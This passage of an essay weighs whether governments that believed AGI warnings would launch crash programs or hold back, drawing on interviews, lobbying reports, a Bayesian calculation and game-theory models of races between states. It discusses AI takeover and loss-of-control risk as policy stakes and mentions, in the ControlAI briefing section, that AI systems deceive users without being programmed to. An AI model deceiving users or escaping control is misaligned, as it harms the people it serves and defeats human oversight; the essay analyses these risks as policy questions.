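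Readers of the Klein interview argued about whether a government can know that AGI is coming. One thought that officials who truly expected AGI would have nationalized the companies or banned their work, so officials who had done neither could not have understood. Another replied that a government is too large and scattered to know anything complicated as a whole, and that some teams understood AGI while others would not know where to begin. The reply fits Biden's Washington better. It also means that the number of officials who expected AGI matters less than whether they included the few people who could start a crash program.

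### Had governments only learned the vocabulary?

In November 2023, shortly after the Bletchley summit, Nate Soares and Oliver Habryka discussed whether the recent government moves on AI should give them hope. Both had worried about AI for years. Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had studied the dangers of superintelligence for about two decades, and Habryka ran LessWrong, an online forum where many people with the same worry write. They published the conversation as *How much to update on recent AI governance moves?* (Habryka and Soares, 2023).

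Soares could not tell whether the world was waking up or was bungling the problem as before, "but now with more of our vocabulary on its lips". Sunak had called loss of control an extreme and improbable case in his opening speech and, as Soares heard it, had avoided the real issues in his closing one. No government had put a real constraint on a laboratory. Soares compared governments' response in 2023 to the Uranium Committee, the slow advisory body that Roosevelt set up in 1939, well before the Manhattan Project. He had thought beforehand that governments might ignore AI, dabble in it or race, and he now judged that they were dabbling.

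Soares drew what little hope he had from the fact that dabbling sometimes turns into serious effort. He wanted governments to take the danger seriously, but the Uranium Committee's successors put their effort into building the bomb. He added that if governments listened to their scientists only as well as Washington had during the Manhattan Project, nearly everything of value would be lost.

Habryka shared some of this suspicion. Governments were setting up bodies to measure AI and labeling many things "AI safety", but he did not expect laboratories to slow down in the next year. Even so, he was a lot more optimistic than he had been nine months earlier. He argued that modern societies burden most new industries with rules, and might drag AI and chipmaking into the same "molasses" even if officials did not understand AGI. That could give the world ten years in which somebody might find a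 solution.

Soares doubted that bureaucracy would work that well. He thought a regulator needs decades, and sometimes one or two disasters, to get from demanding paperwork to banning something in practice. In the meantime, a better training method could make rules about large amounts of computation useless. He said that American regulators slow down new medicines but not experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Habryka suspected that they slow those experiments too.

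If Soares was right, officials should have dropped the safety language once keeping it meant giving something up, and they largely did. Trump revoked the duty to report training runs in January 2025, and within five months Britain and the United States had both taken the word "safety" out of their institutes' names. The main evidence against Soares is the forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026, a real constraint of the kind he had found missing. He had said he would be a little surprised, but not terribly, if governments became serious by his standards within three years. Those three years ended in November 2026, two months after Trump rejected a slowdown.

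The two men also disagreed about what the companies would say. Habryka saw about a 35% chance that Altman, Amodei and Musk would all say within two years that they would like to be shut down together with everyone else. Soares expected them to answer "but china". Ten months after Habryka's deadline, Amodei called for a joint slowdown, which is less than a shutdown. The president gave the "but china" answer that Soares had expected from the companies.

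### How many officials had heard the argument?

In 2026 the head of CeSIA, a French think tank that works on AI safety, argued that officials had mostly not heard the warnings properly, rather than rejected them. The writer estimated that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers had never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) sorts policymakers into four levels. Those at Level 0 know that serious people think there is a big problem, those at Level 1 believe it themselves, those at Level 2 push for safety, and those at Level 3 push for it even when that requires some sacrifice. The writer's median meeting with a senior policymaker started below Level 0.

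Legislators in Washington had come further. Forty members of Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, but the writer counted only about three at Level 3. International bodies lagged behind. Of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, 518 mentioned cyberattacks or cybersecurity, 15 mentioned superintelligence and one mentioned "takeover". The writer later accepted a reader's correction that about 7% of submissions raised loss of control using other terms, though fewer than 1% discussed human extinction or permanent loss of power.

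The writer also explained why the 2023 warnings might have had so little lasting effect. People seldom change their minds after hearing something once. In one well-known study, ten-minute conversations on voters' doorsteps shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and such conversations are among the most persuasive methods researchers have measured. A minister with twenty other priorities who heard about the extinction statement on the news would have been persuaded less.

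The writer admitted a stake in the argument, since CeSIA exists to hold such conversations. But campaigners elsewhere reported much the same. Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, gave 140 introductory briefings to British lawmakers and their staff between September 2024 and February 2026. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she wrote that many had been unfamiliar with the subject a year before. They were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users, no engineer has programmed it to do so. She also quoted an American advocate who met a member of Congress in February 2025. The member did not know that people cannot simply read what goes on inside a language model.

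Most of these conversations took place after 2024. If lawmakers still knew so little by then, belief was probably low in 2023 and 2024, and it rose later. ControlAI reported that lawmakers who had never heard of the risks often supported its campaign after a single meeting. By July 2026, more than 125 British lawmakers wanted the government to formally recognize superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, according to Fortune (2026). But a signature requires little of a lawmaker, and those who accept a campaigner's invitation are probably more open to the message than those who decline.

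Dean Ball, an American AI policy analyst, came away from a summit in Delhi with a different explanation. He thought policymakers had heard about AGI and dismissed it because the idea sounds like an American imperialist construct outside the United States. The difference matters to campaigners deciding what to do next, but on both accounts officials did not believe the warning.

Ignorance among legislators does not settle whether a president would have started a crash program. The congressional leaders who funded the atomic bomb knew almost nothing about it. A crash program needs a few convinced people in positions to start it, and Buchanan and some of his colleagues held positions close to those.

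### Companies were already building it

Sullivan contrasted AI with the great technological advances of the past 80 years, many of which came from public research, funding or purchasing. Buchanan made the same point to Schneider, calling AI probably the first revolutionary technology since the railroad to come almost entirely from private companies. Private firms had also worked on the bomb and the space program, but the government was "cutting the check" for those.

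If this is why no program appeared, we would expect governments to have helped their companies and bought from them, as Washington did. The day after Biden signed his national security memorandum, Vivek Chilukuri wrote in a commentary for the Center for a New American Security (2024) that "This isn't the Manhattan Project". The AI industry also differed from the arms industry, where the government is the main customer of a few large firms, because AI companies sold mostly to other private companies.

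The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, went further. *The AGI Mythology* described the American government under both Biden and Trump as the AI companies' "chief enabler", ready to push them ahead in a race to AGI through investment, executive power and a refusal to regulate. On this view, the state had already joined the race, and looking for government laboratories would miss its involvement. The description fits Trump's second term better than Biden's, since Biden's executive order put a small burden on the leading companies.

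Private AI companies don't fully explain the lack of crash programs, because most countries had no company at the frontier. Those countries most needed a state program if they wanted their own AGI. Britain began moving toward one in April 2023 but then changed course. The EU offered start-ups access to its supercomputers instead of building models itself. Cost alone may have deterred both.

A government can also compete hard without running its own laboratory. Buchanan wanted someone to do for AI what Admiral Hyman Rickover had done for nuclear power when he put reactors into American submarines. He feared that America would invent the technology and other countries would learn to fight with it. He compared this to the tank, which the British and French introduced in the First World War and the Germans used to overrun Europe at the start of the Second. An official with this worry wants the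 armed forces to adopt private models faster and sees little need for a state program to train new ones.

### Slow government

Buchanan's account also supports the idea that governments are simply slow. He and others who joined the White House in 2021 had been convinced since 2020 that computing power was the key to AI. They had Sullivan's support, and the chip controls needed no money from Congress, but the rules still took until October 2022.

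Biden wanted to move quickly on AI in 2023. His chief of staff, Jeff Zients, remembered him saying "We can't move at a normal government pace", according to VentureBeat, and Biden issued his executive order five months after the extinction statement. Buchanan thought the government had hired more than a thousand people for AI work in 2023 and 2024. So officials could act quickly when they wanted to, and they set up testing and reporting rather than a state AGI project. But a very large program would have needed Congress, which was much slower.

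Slowness also becomes a weaker explanation for the lack of a crash program with each year that passes. Roosevelt took a little over two years to act on the first warnings about an atomic bomb, and the same delay after the pause letter would have ended in mid-2025. Trump brought in his own advisers and priorities when he succeeded Biden, which may have restarted the process, but by December 2026 he had also been in office for nearly two years.

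### Landau-Taylor's objection

The writer Ben Landau-Taylor finds the lack of a crash program no reassurance, because the American government had not yet been convinced that AI was important. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025), he argued that a convinced government would pay for military research, as he believed it had done with every powerful new technology in the past hundred years, rather than regulate AI to a halt. The work would move from private companies to the state, probably to the military, and probably with the same researchers.

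Landau-Taylor drew this conclusion from what happened when the same people warned entrepreneurs. Peter Thiel, a donor to Yudkowsky's institute, met the founder of DeepMind at one of the institute's events and became the company's first investor. Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference and helped found OpenAI months later. Landau-Taylor saw no reason to expect a different result from legislators. He wrote that in 2013 he had put the arms-race objection to two leaders of the movement, and that both called it entirely plausible but neither explained why the benefits of raising awareness would outweigh the harm.

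Landau-Taylor doubts that AGI is near, so he is not arguing from alarm, and his theory fits the lack of a crash program in 2023 and 2024. But it would fit almost any period without one, since a defender can always say that officials were not yet convinced. He also gave no list of the technologies he had in mind. Buchanan's railroad comparison suggests that AI could be an exception, because private investors were already paying for what the government would otherwise have had to fund. It is also doubtful that officials would react as entrepreneurs do, because an entrepreneur who thinks AI will be immensely powerful can do little about it except build or invest, while an official can also regulate.

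His theory does predict that military demand for AI and state control over research will grow as belief spreads. Gary Marcus, who testified beside Altman in 2023, thinks this has begun. Early in 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a term it usually reserves for Chinese companies suspected of spying (Thompson, 2026, *American Democracy as We Know It Might Not Survive This Technology*). In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus blamed people who had exaggerated how soon AGI would come. Building on an essay by Casey Mock, he wrote that government had started to believe them "and to try to seize the tech".

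Marcus was more careful about Hegseth's own motives, attributing them only "perhaps in part" to the hype. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, Hegseth's department signed a contract with OpenAI. This is good evidence that the American military wants AI on its own terms, but it does little to show a plan to take over AGI research, because Hegseth went to another supplier.

### How far the calm should change anyone's mind

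A simple calculation shows how much the answer depends on whether governments believed the warnings. Suppose a government is either prone to racing or prone to restraint, and that the two are equally likely before we look at what it did. A government prone to racing will often respond to a warning it believes with a crash program, while one prone to restraint almost never will.

Let b be the chance that governments believed the warning. Let q be the chance that a racing-prone government that believed it would start a program within the period. A racing-prone government then starts one with probability b × q, and shows no program with probability 1 − bq. For governments prone to restraint, put the chance of no program at 0.97, which leaves a little room for a program that starts for some other reason. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then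 gives:

Probability of "prone to restraint" = 0.97 / (0.97 + 1 − bq)

If q is 0.7 and there was only a 20% chance that governments believed the warning (b = 0.2), bq is 0.14. A racing-prone government would then show no program 86% of the time, and the probability of restraint rises only from 50% to about 53%. If b is 0.9, a racing-prone government would show no program only 37% of the time, and the probability of restraint rises to about 72%. These figures are invented, as Grace's were in her game, but they show how much the result depends on whether governments believed the warning.

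| Chance that governments believed (b) | Probability of restraint if q = 0.7 | Probability of restraint if q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 53% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 72% | 57% |

If officials doubted that AGI was near, or had never heard the argument, b in the formula was low. If companies were already doing the work, or governments were slow, q was low even for a government eager to race. Every explanation except acceptance of the danger therefore moves the answer back toward 50%.

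The formula gives b and q equal weight because it uses only their product. In practice belief, b, matters most, because informed people disagree about it most and because a low value limits how much any other evidence can change the result. Raising b from 0.2 to 0.9 adds 19 points to the probability of restraint. With b at 0.2, even certainty that a convinced racer would start a program raises that probability only to 55%. Someone who takes the Bletchley Declaration at face value might choose 0.9, while someone persuaded by Soares or by CeSIA's head would choose 0.2 or less.

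The conclusion also depends on the starting odds, so two reasonable people can see the same lack of a crash program and still disagree widely. A pessimist who starts with a 20% chance that governments are prone to restraint ends at 22% if governments' belief in the warnings was low and at about 40% if it was high.

### Why several calm governments do not count separately

Washington, London, Brussels and Beijing all declined to start a program, but their decisions count as four separate pieces of evidence only if they were independent. If they had been, the probability of restraint would rise to about 62% with b at 0.2 and to 98% with b at 0.9.

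The four governments did not decide independently. The same scientists and company heads warned several of them in the same few weeks, and their officials met at the same summits and read the same statement. Britain and the United States planned their testing together. If the warning failed to convince one government, it probably failed to convince the others too, for similar reasons. In the extreme case, where all four believed it or none did, the probability of restraint is at most about 55% when b is 0.2, no matter how many countries stayed calm.

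Governments also copy one another, which makes the four cases even less independent. The fear that warnings would start a race assumes that rivals follow whoever moves first. If Washington had started a crash program, Beijing might have followed, so China may lack one partly because the United States does. Because the four governments were watching one another, they are closer to one case than to four.

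### The effect of 2026

Mythos gave officials a working system to react to, so b was probably higher in 2026 than in 2023, though perhaps by less than the alarm suggested. CeSIA's head found that the model helped in meetings with ministers' advisers when the subject was cyberattacks, but that people did not go beyond that subject, and some asked "isn't it just hype?" CeSIA's head argued that an alarming event persuades only people who already think such an event would show that AI is dangerous.

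Trump's position makes b harder to choose. He rejected the claim that AI might escape control, but he accepted that whoever won AI would win. Believing in AI's power is enough for an official to want a crash program, even without the fear of losing control. Suppose, then, that b rose to 0.5.

The period was also much shorter, with only eight months between the announcement of Mythos in April and early December, compared with the more than two years Washington took to approve the atomic bomb project. Even a convinced government prone to racing might not have visibly started to race in that time, so q should fall, perhaps to 0.25. Then bq is about 0.13, slightly less than the 0.14 in the earlier calculation with low belief.

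On these figures, the 2026 episode alone raises the probability of restraint from 50% to about 53%, the same small increase as before. Combining it with the 2023 and 2024 evidence gives about 56% if the two episodes are treated as independent. If belief stays at 0.5 and Washington still has no program in 2028, q would be back near 0.7, and the second episode alone would raise the probability from 50% to about 60%.

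## Would a government that fully believed the warnings race or hold back?

Few of the officials described so far both expected AGI soon and accepted that it might escape control, so their behavior is a poor guide to what a fully convinced government would do. Several researchers have tried to work this out with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. The answer depends mainly on whether officials think losing control of AI would be much worse than losing to a rival, but also on how far they trust the rival to hold back.

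### A two-country example

As Grace's game suggested, a government's response to a warning depends a good deal on whether officials conclude that the prize is large or that the danger is large. An example with invented payoffs shows how these two messages can have opposite effects on the decision to race. Two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 60. A country that wins the race gets 100 and the loser gets 0. In a catastrophe each gets −1,000, and one country racing alone brings a 5% risk of catastrophe.

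If its rival holds back, a country that races therefore has a 95% chance of getting 100 and a 5% chance of getting −1,000. Racing is worth 95 − 50 = 45 on average, less than the 60 the country gets by holding back. If officials put the risk at only 2%, racing is worth 98 − 20 = 78, and they should race. They should also race if they accept the 5% risk but think the prize is worth 200, because racing is then worth 190 − 50 = 140.

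| What officials believe | Racing alone | Holding back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize 100, risk 5% | 45 | 60 | Hold back |
| Prize 100, risk 2% | 78 | 60 | Race |
| Prize 200, risk 5% | 140 | 60 | Race |
| Prize 200, risk 12% | 56 | 60 | Hold back |

For a prize W, racing is better whenever the risk is below (W − 60) / (W + 1,000). This threshold is about 3.6% for a prize of 100 and 11.7% for a prize of 200. A warning leads officials to hold back if it pushes their estimate of the risk above the threshold. It starts a race if it raises their estimate of the prize enough that the threshold rises faster than their estimate of the risk.

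An official who already valued the prize at 100 and put the risk at 2% was inclined to race before anyone warned him. Convincing him that the risk is 5% would stop him, unless the same conversation also convinced him that the prize is worth 200. An official who thought of AI as an ordinary technology, worth no more to a winner than to countries that share it, had no reason to race. Campos worried about this second official, who gains a reason to race if he takes in only the warning's message about power.

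### What if the rival races?

Holding back looks worse if the rival might race. Suppose the risk stays at 5% when both countries race and each is equally likely to win. A country that holds back while its rival races gets 0 if all goes well and −1,000 if it does not, or −50 on average. If it races too, its average is 47.5 − 50 = −2.5, so it does better to race when its rival does.

At a 5% risk, each country does best to copy the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, and it has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing. At 2% it becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

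Trust matters only in the first of these games, and officials who take the danger more seriously need much less of it to hold back. A country that puts the risk at 5% should hold back if it is at least 76% sure that its rival will too, while one that puts the risk at 20% needs to be only 18% sure. If a second racer doubled the risk from 5% to 10%, holding back would be slightly better even against a rival that was certain to race.

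### Models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity.

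In the model, if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of µ/(en), capped at 1, which is total safety. Here µ is the importance of capability relative to safety, and e is the enmity between teams. With µ at 1, two completely hostile teams each choose 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams it is 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, it falls to zero. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the risk for two completely hostile teams rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts back on safety.

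Every team in this model understands the danger perfectly, and most still take risks. Belief in the danger is therefore not enough to make a race safe. But Armstrong and his colleagues assumed that every team was trying to build the AI, so their result has little bearing on whether a government would enter the race. They also capped enmity at 1, so no team prefers a disaster to a rival's victory. They mentioned that some teams might, but left that case out.

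*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause. If a racing state wins, it faces a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure the researchers based on expert surveys. A pausing state takes no such risk but develops superintelligence more slowly. The model sets the benefit of winning safely at 1 and measures the harm from losing control on the same scale, where it can exceed 1.

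If the two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and capability largely determines who wins, the model gives two thresholds. Both states race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each state does better to pause even if the other races. In between, each does best to copy the other. Doubling the uncertainty about the technology lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that cuts corners can no longer count on winning.

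These thresholds are low for anyone who thinks losing control means extinction. But the researchers assumed that both states know the true cost, choose only once and act as single rational actors. They acknowledged that leaders facing elections might choose differently.

They also argued that governments see the danger as increasingly serious, citing Biden's executive order, the Bletchley summit and the safety institutes. This part of their case is weaker because officials could have done all of that while only half believing the warnings, and because the researchers did not discuss Trump's revocation of the order. Two of the seven worked with the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

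In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions of people who want to race, but argue that those assumptions favor holding back. The assumptions are that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and want above all to survive.

If AI would give the winner a decisive advantage, a rival has good reason to attack the project's data centers or chip factories before it succeeds. The leader could try secrecy, but a rival whose spies get in will keep up, and one whose spies fail has more reason to attack. Losing control of the AI would also be more likely, because it would give a decisive advantage only if it improved too fast for rivals to catch up, which would leave engineers very little time to learn to control it. Finally, a system that could defeat any army would give the few people in charge of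 it power over their own country, so America could lose its democracy even if it won the race.

Katzke and Futerman concluded that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, two states that cooperate get 10 each and two that race get 1 each, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. On these numbers, a state does better by holding back if it is more than about 11% sure that its rival will too. Inspections would therefore not have to be perfect, and the enormous data centers needed to race are hard to hide. They conceded that this would change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to manage with much less computing power.

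Katzke and Futerman's conclusion depends heavily on the payoffs they chose. They assumed that a state racing alone gets only a fifth of what it gets from cooperation, and a government that expected to dominate the world would not accept that figure. Their argument about war is harder to dismiss, because it grows stronger as the prize gets larger.

*Against racing to AGI* starts from a prisoner's dilemma and changes it step by step. At first, two states that hold back get 3 each, two that race get 2 each, and a state that races alone gets 4 while the other gets 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then cut the payoff for mutual racing to 1, because a race makes several catastrophes more likely, namely AI takeover, misuse, preventive war, a cascade of social breakdowns and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Technical work on making AI obey its makers would address only the danger of AI takeover.

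They also cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubted that being first would mean dominating everyone else. A state might need to be far ahead to dominate, and rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centers. Racing alone is now worth the same as mutual restraint, so racing is no longer always the better choice.

But racing is never the worse choice on these payoffs, and it is better against a rival that races, so even slight doubt that the rival will hold back would favor racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case therefore depends on changing what the rival does. They took no position on whether to race against a rival that was certain to race, because they thought no government was certain to. They proposed safety agreements with inspections and perhaps severe economic sanctions.

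A convinced government might also try to stop its rivals by force. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that got too far ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought this might give states more time. But it works only if every major government believes that advanced AI is dangerous or decisive. If laboratories learned to resist hacking, states could threaten them only with missiles.

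RAND, which had advised Biden's officials on AI, published two models of its own. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, allows either kind of game to arise, according to Roussel and colleagues, depending partly on what states believe about the costs and when AGI will come. Root (2026) concluded in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding the accumulating risks of misuse and misalignment to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

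The agreement among these researchers is weaker evidence than it appears from the number of papers. Dung helped write three of the works cited here, including the one by Rendall and colleagues. A game-theory model's result also depends on the payoffs it assumes, and nobody has measured the payoffs that real leaders have in mind.

### The case for leading

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the danger of superintelligence was a reason to lead in developing it. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that it would give a military advantage comparable perhaps only to nuclear weapons, and that dictators could use it to conquer other countries and control their own people completely. He thought an accident would be most likely in a close race, because each side would be too frightened of the other to be careful.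 A country with "a healthy lead" could give up some of it to work on safety when development became dangerous.

He thought a safety treaty was "fanciful" because governments that took AGI seriously enough to fear it would also see that a few months' delay might leave them behind for good. Each would then be tempted to break out of the treaty. In the two-country example, he expected governments to learn of the prize along with the danger and to give the prize more weight.

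The formal models support part of his argument. When the teams in Armstrong's model know one another's capabilities, the leader's level of safety rises in proportion to its lead. But a lead makes the country behind less cautious, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. By Roussel's formulas, a state with a 95% chance of winning will pause whatever its rival does. The rival will pause only if it thinks losing control is at least 3.9 times as bad as winning is good, compared with 1.6 times when the two are level.

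Rendall and colleagues objected that Aschenbrenner had assumed China would let America reach superintelligence without going to war to stop it. Once it had superintelligence, America would have to intimidate China into accepting a safety regime, or disarm it. They also doubted that an American government would use its lead to work on safety, noting that the Trump administration had shown little concern about controlling superintelligence. An American monopoly, they argued, might also help a dictator at home. *Against Aschenbrenner* adds that calling AI a matter of national survival makes the race he described more likely.

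Amodei made a related proposal in October 2024. He wanted a coalition of democracies to secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking tools from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority while offering to share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. Its adversaries would eventually find it better to stop competing and accept the offer. He hoped for an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed that year, and democracies had the upper hand.

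Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute replied that month in *The Hopium Wars* that such a coalition would virtually guarantee that China raced too, and that both sides would cut corners. He wrote that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but that in a "suicide race" both lose if either finishes, because engineers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He wanted each country to set national safety standards and push ahead with AI that people can control. AGI would have to wait until its makers could show that it met the standards, much as a drug company must show that a medicine is safe before selling it.

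Tegmark's reply works if AGI would almost certainly escape control, and Amodei did not believe that. But Amodei's plan also depends on China accepting defeat peacefully, and neither he nor Aschenbrenner gave a strong reason to expect that. By September 2026 Amodei was asking for a joint slowdown and talks with China.

### Which loss is worse?

A reader of Tegmark's essay thought the main disagreement was whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. The reader noted that Amodei put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5–25%, and guessed that he put the chance of permanent authoritarianism, if nobody acted to prevent it, at 50–75%. Someone with those beliefs could take the warnings seriously and still want to race.

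The result of the two-country example depends largely on this disagreement. With catastrophe at −1,000, a country that trusts its rival to hold back will do the same if the risk is above 3.6%. If officials think catastrophe is no worse than defeat, so that both are worth 0, the risk has to exceed 40%. If they instead think defeat is as bad as extinction, so that both are worth −1,000, the threshold stays at 3.6%, but at a 5% risk a country would have to be 97% sure that its rival will hold back, instead of 76%.

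*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post by a philosophy teacher, gives a general rule for how much risk of doom makes mutual restraint stable. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough. If it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. How bad it is to lose does not affect this threshold, but it does affect how much trust a country needs. The post was partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a supporter of racing, who claimed that the risk would have to be "well north of 50%". That is true only if doom is no worse than winning is good.

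A reader of the post pointed out that leaders might have private reasons to race. A president who expected superintelligence to cure aging could gain decades of life by hurrying, so racing might seem more worthwhile to the president than to the country.

Katzke and Futerman showed how a cautious state could still choose to build. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if Washington does not, leading to either lost control or Chinese domination. If Washington considers those two outcomes equally bad, it will build despite the 10% risk of human extinction. It would hold back only if something, such as inspections, lowered its estimate of the risk from China below 10%.

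### How officials rank the two losses

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recalled the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warned that similar reasoning could push some officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. Arthur Compton, a Manhattan Project physicist, took the opposite view when scientists feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He said it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. The scientists went ahead after calculating that the risk was very small, so nobody learned whether the government would have agreed with Compton.

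Later history gives more support to the pessimists. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, which Rendall and colleagues took as a sign that a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. The scholar Nathan Sears argued that governments failed to remove threats to all of humanity in the twentieth century because they put national security first. In a war game about an AI race, the countries that fell behind regularly resorted to military conflict. But players in a game do not face real consequences. Cold War leaders could also hope that their rivals would never fire, while a country that builds an uncontrollable AI cannot rely on anyone's restraint.

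Officials have rarely said in public whether losing the AGI race to a rival would be worse than losing control of AGI. Kuiken, who proposed the American Manhattan Project for AGI, came closest when, asked about losing control, he said he would rather his own government had AGI than China's. Trump accepted that the race was worth winning but dismissed the danger of losing control, so he has not said which loss he would choose if he believed in both. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, called losing control of AGI catastrophic, but Britain was not close to building it. Xi has called for AI to stay under human control, and China's published plans do not suggest a race to superintelligence, although outsiders cannot tell how he would act if China were ahead.
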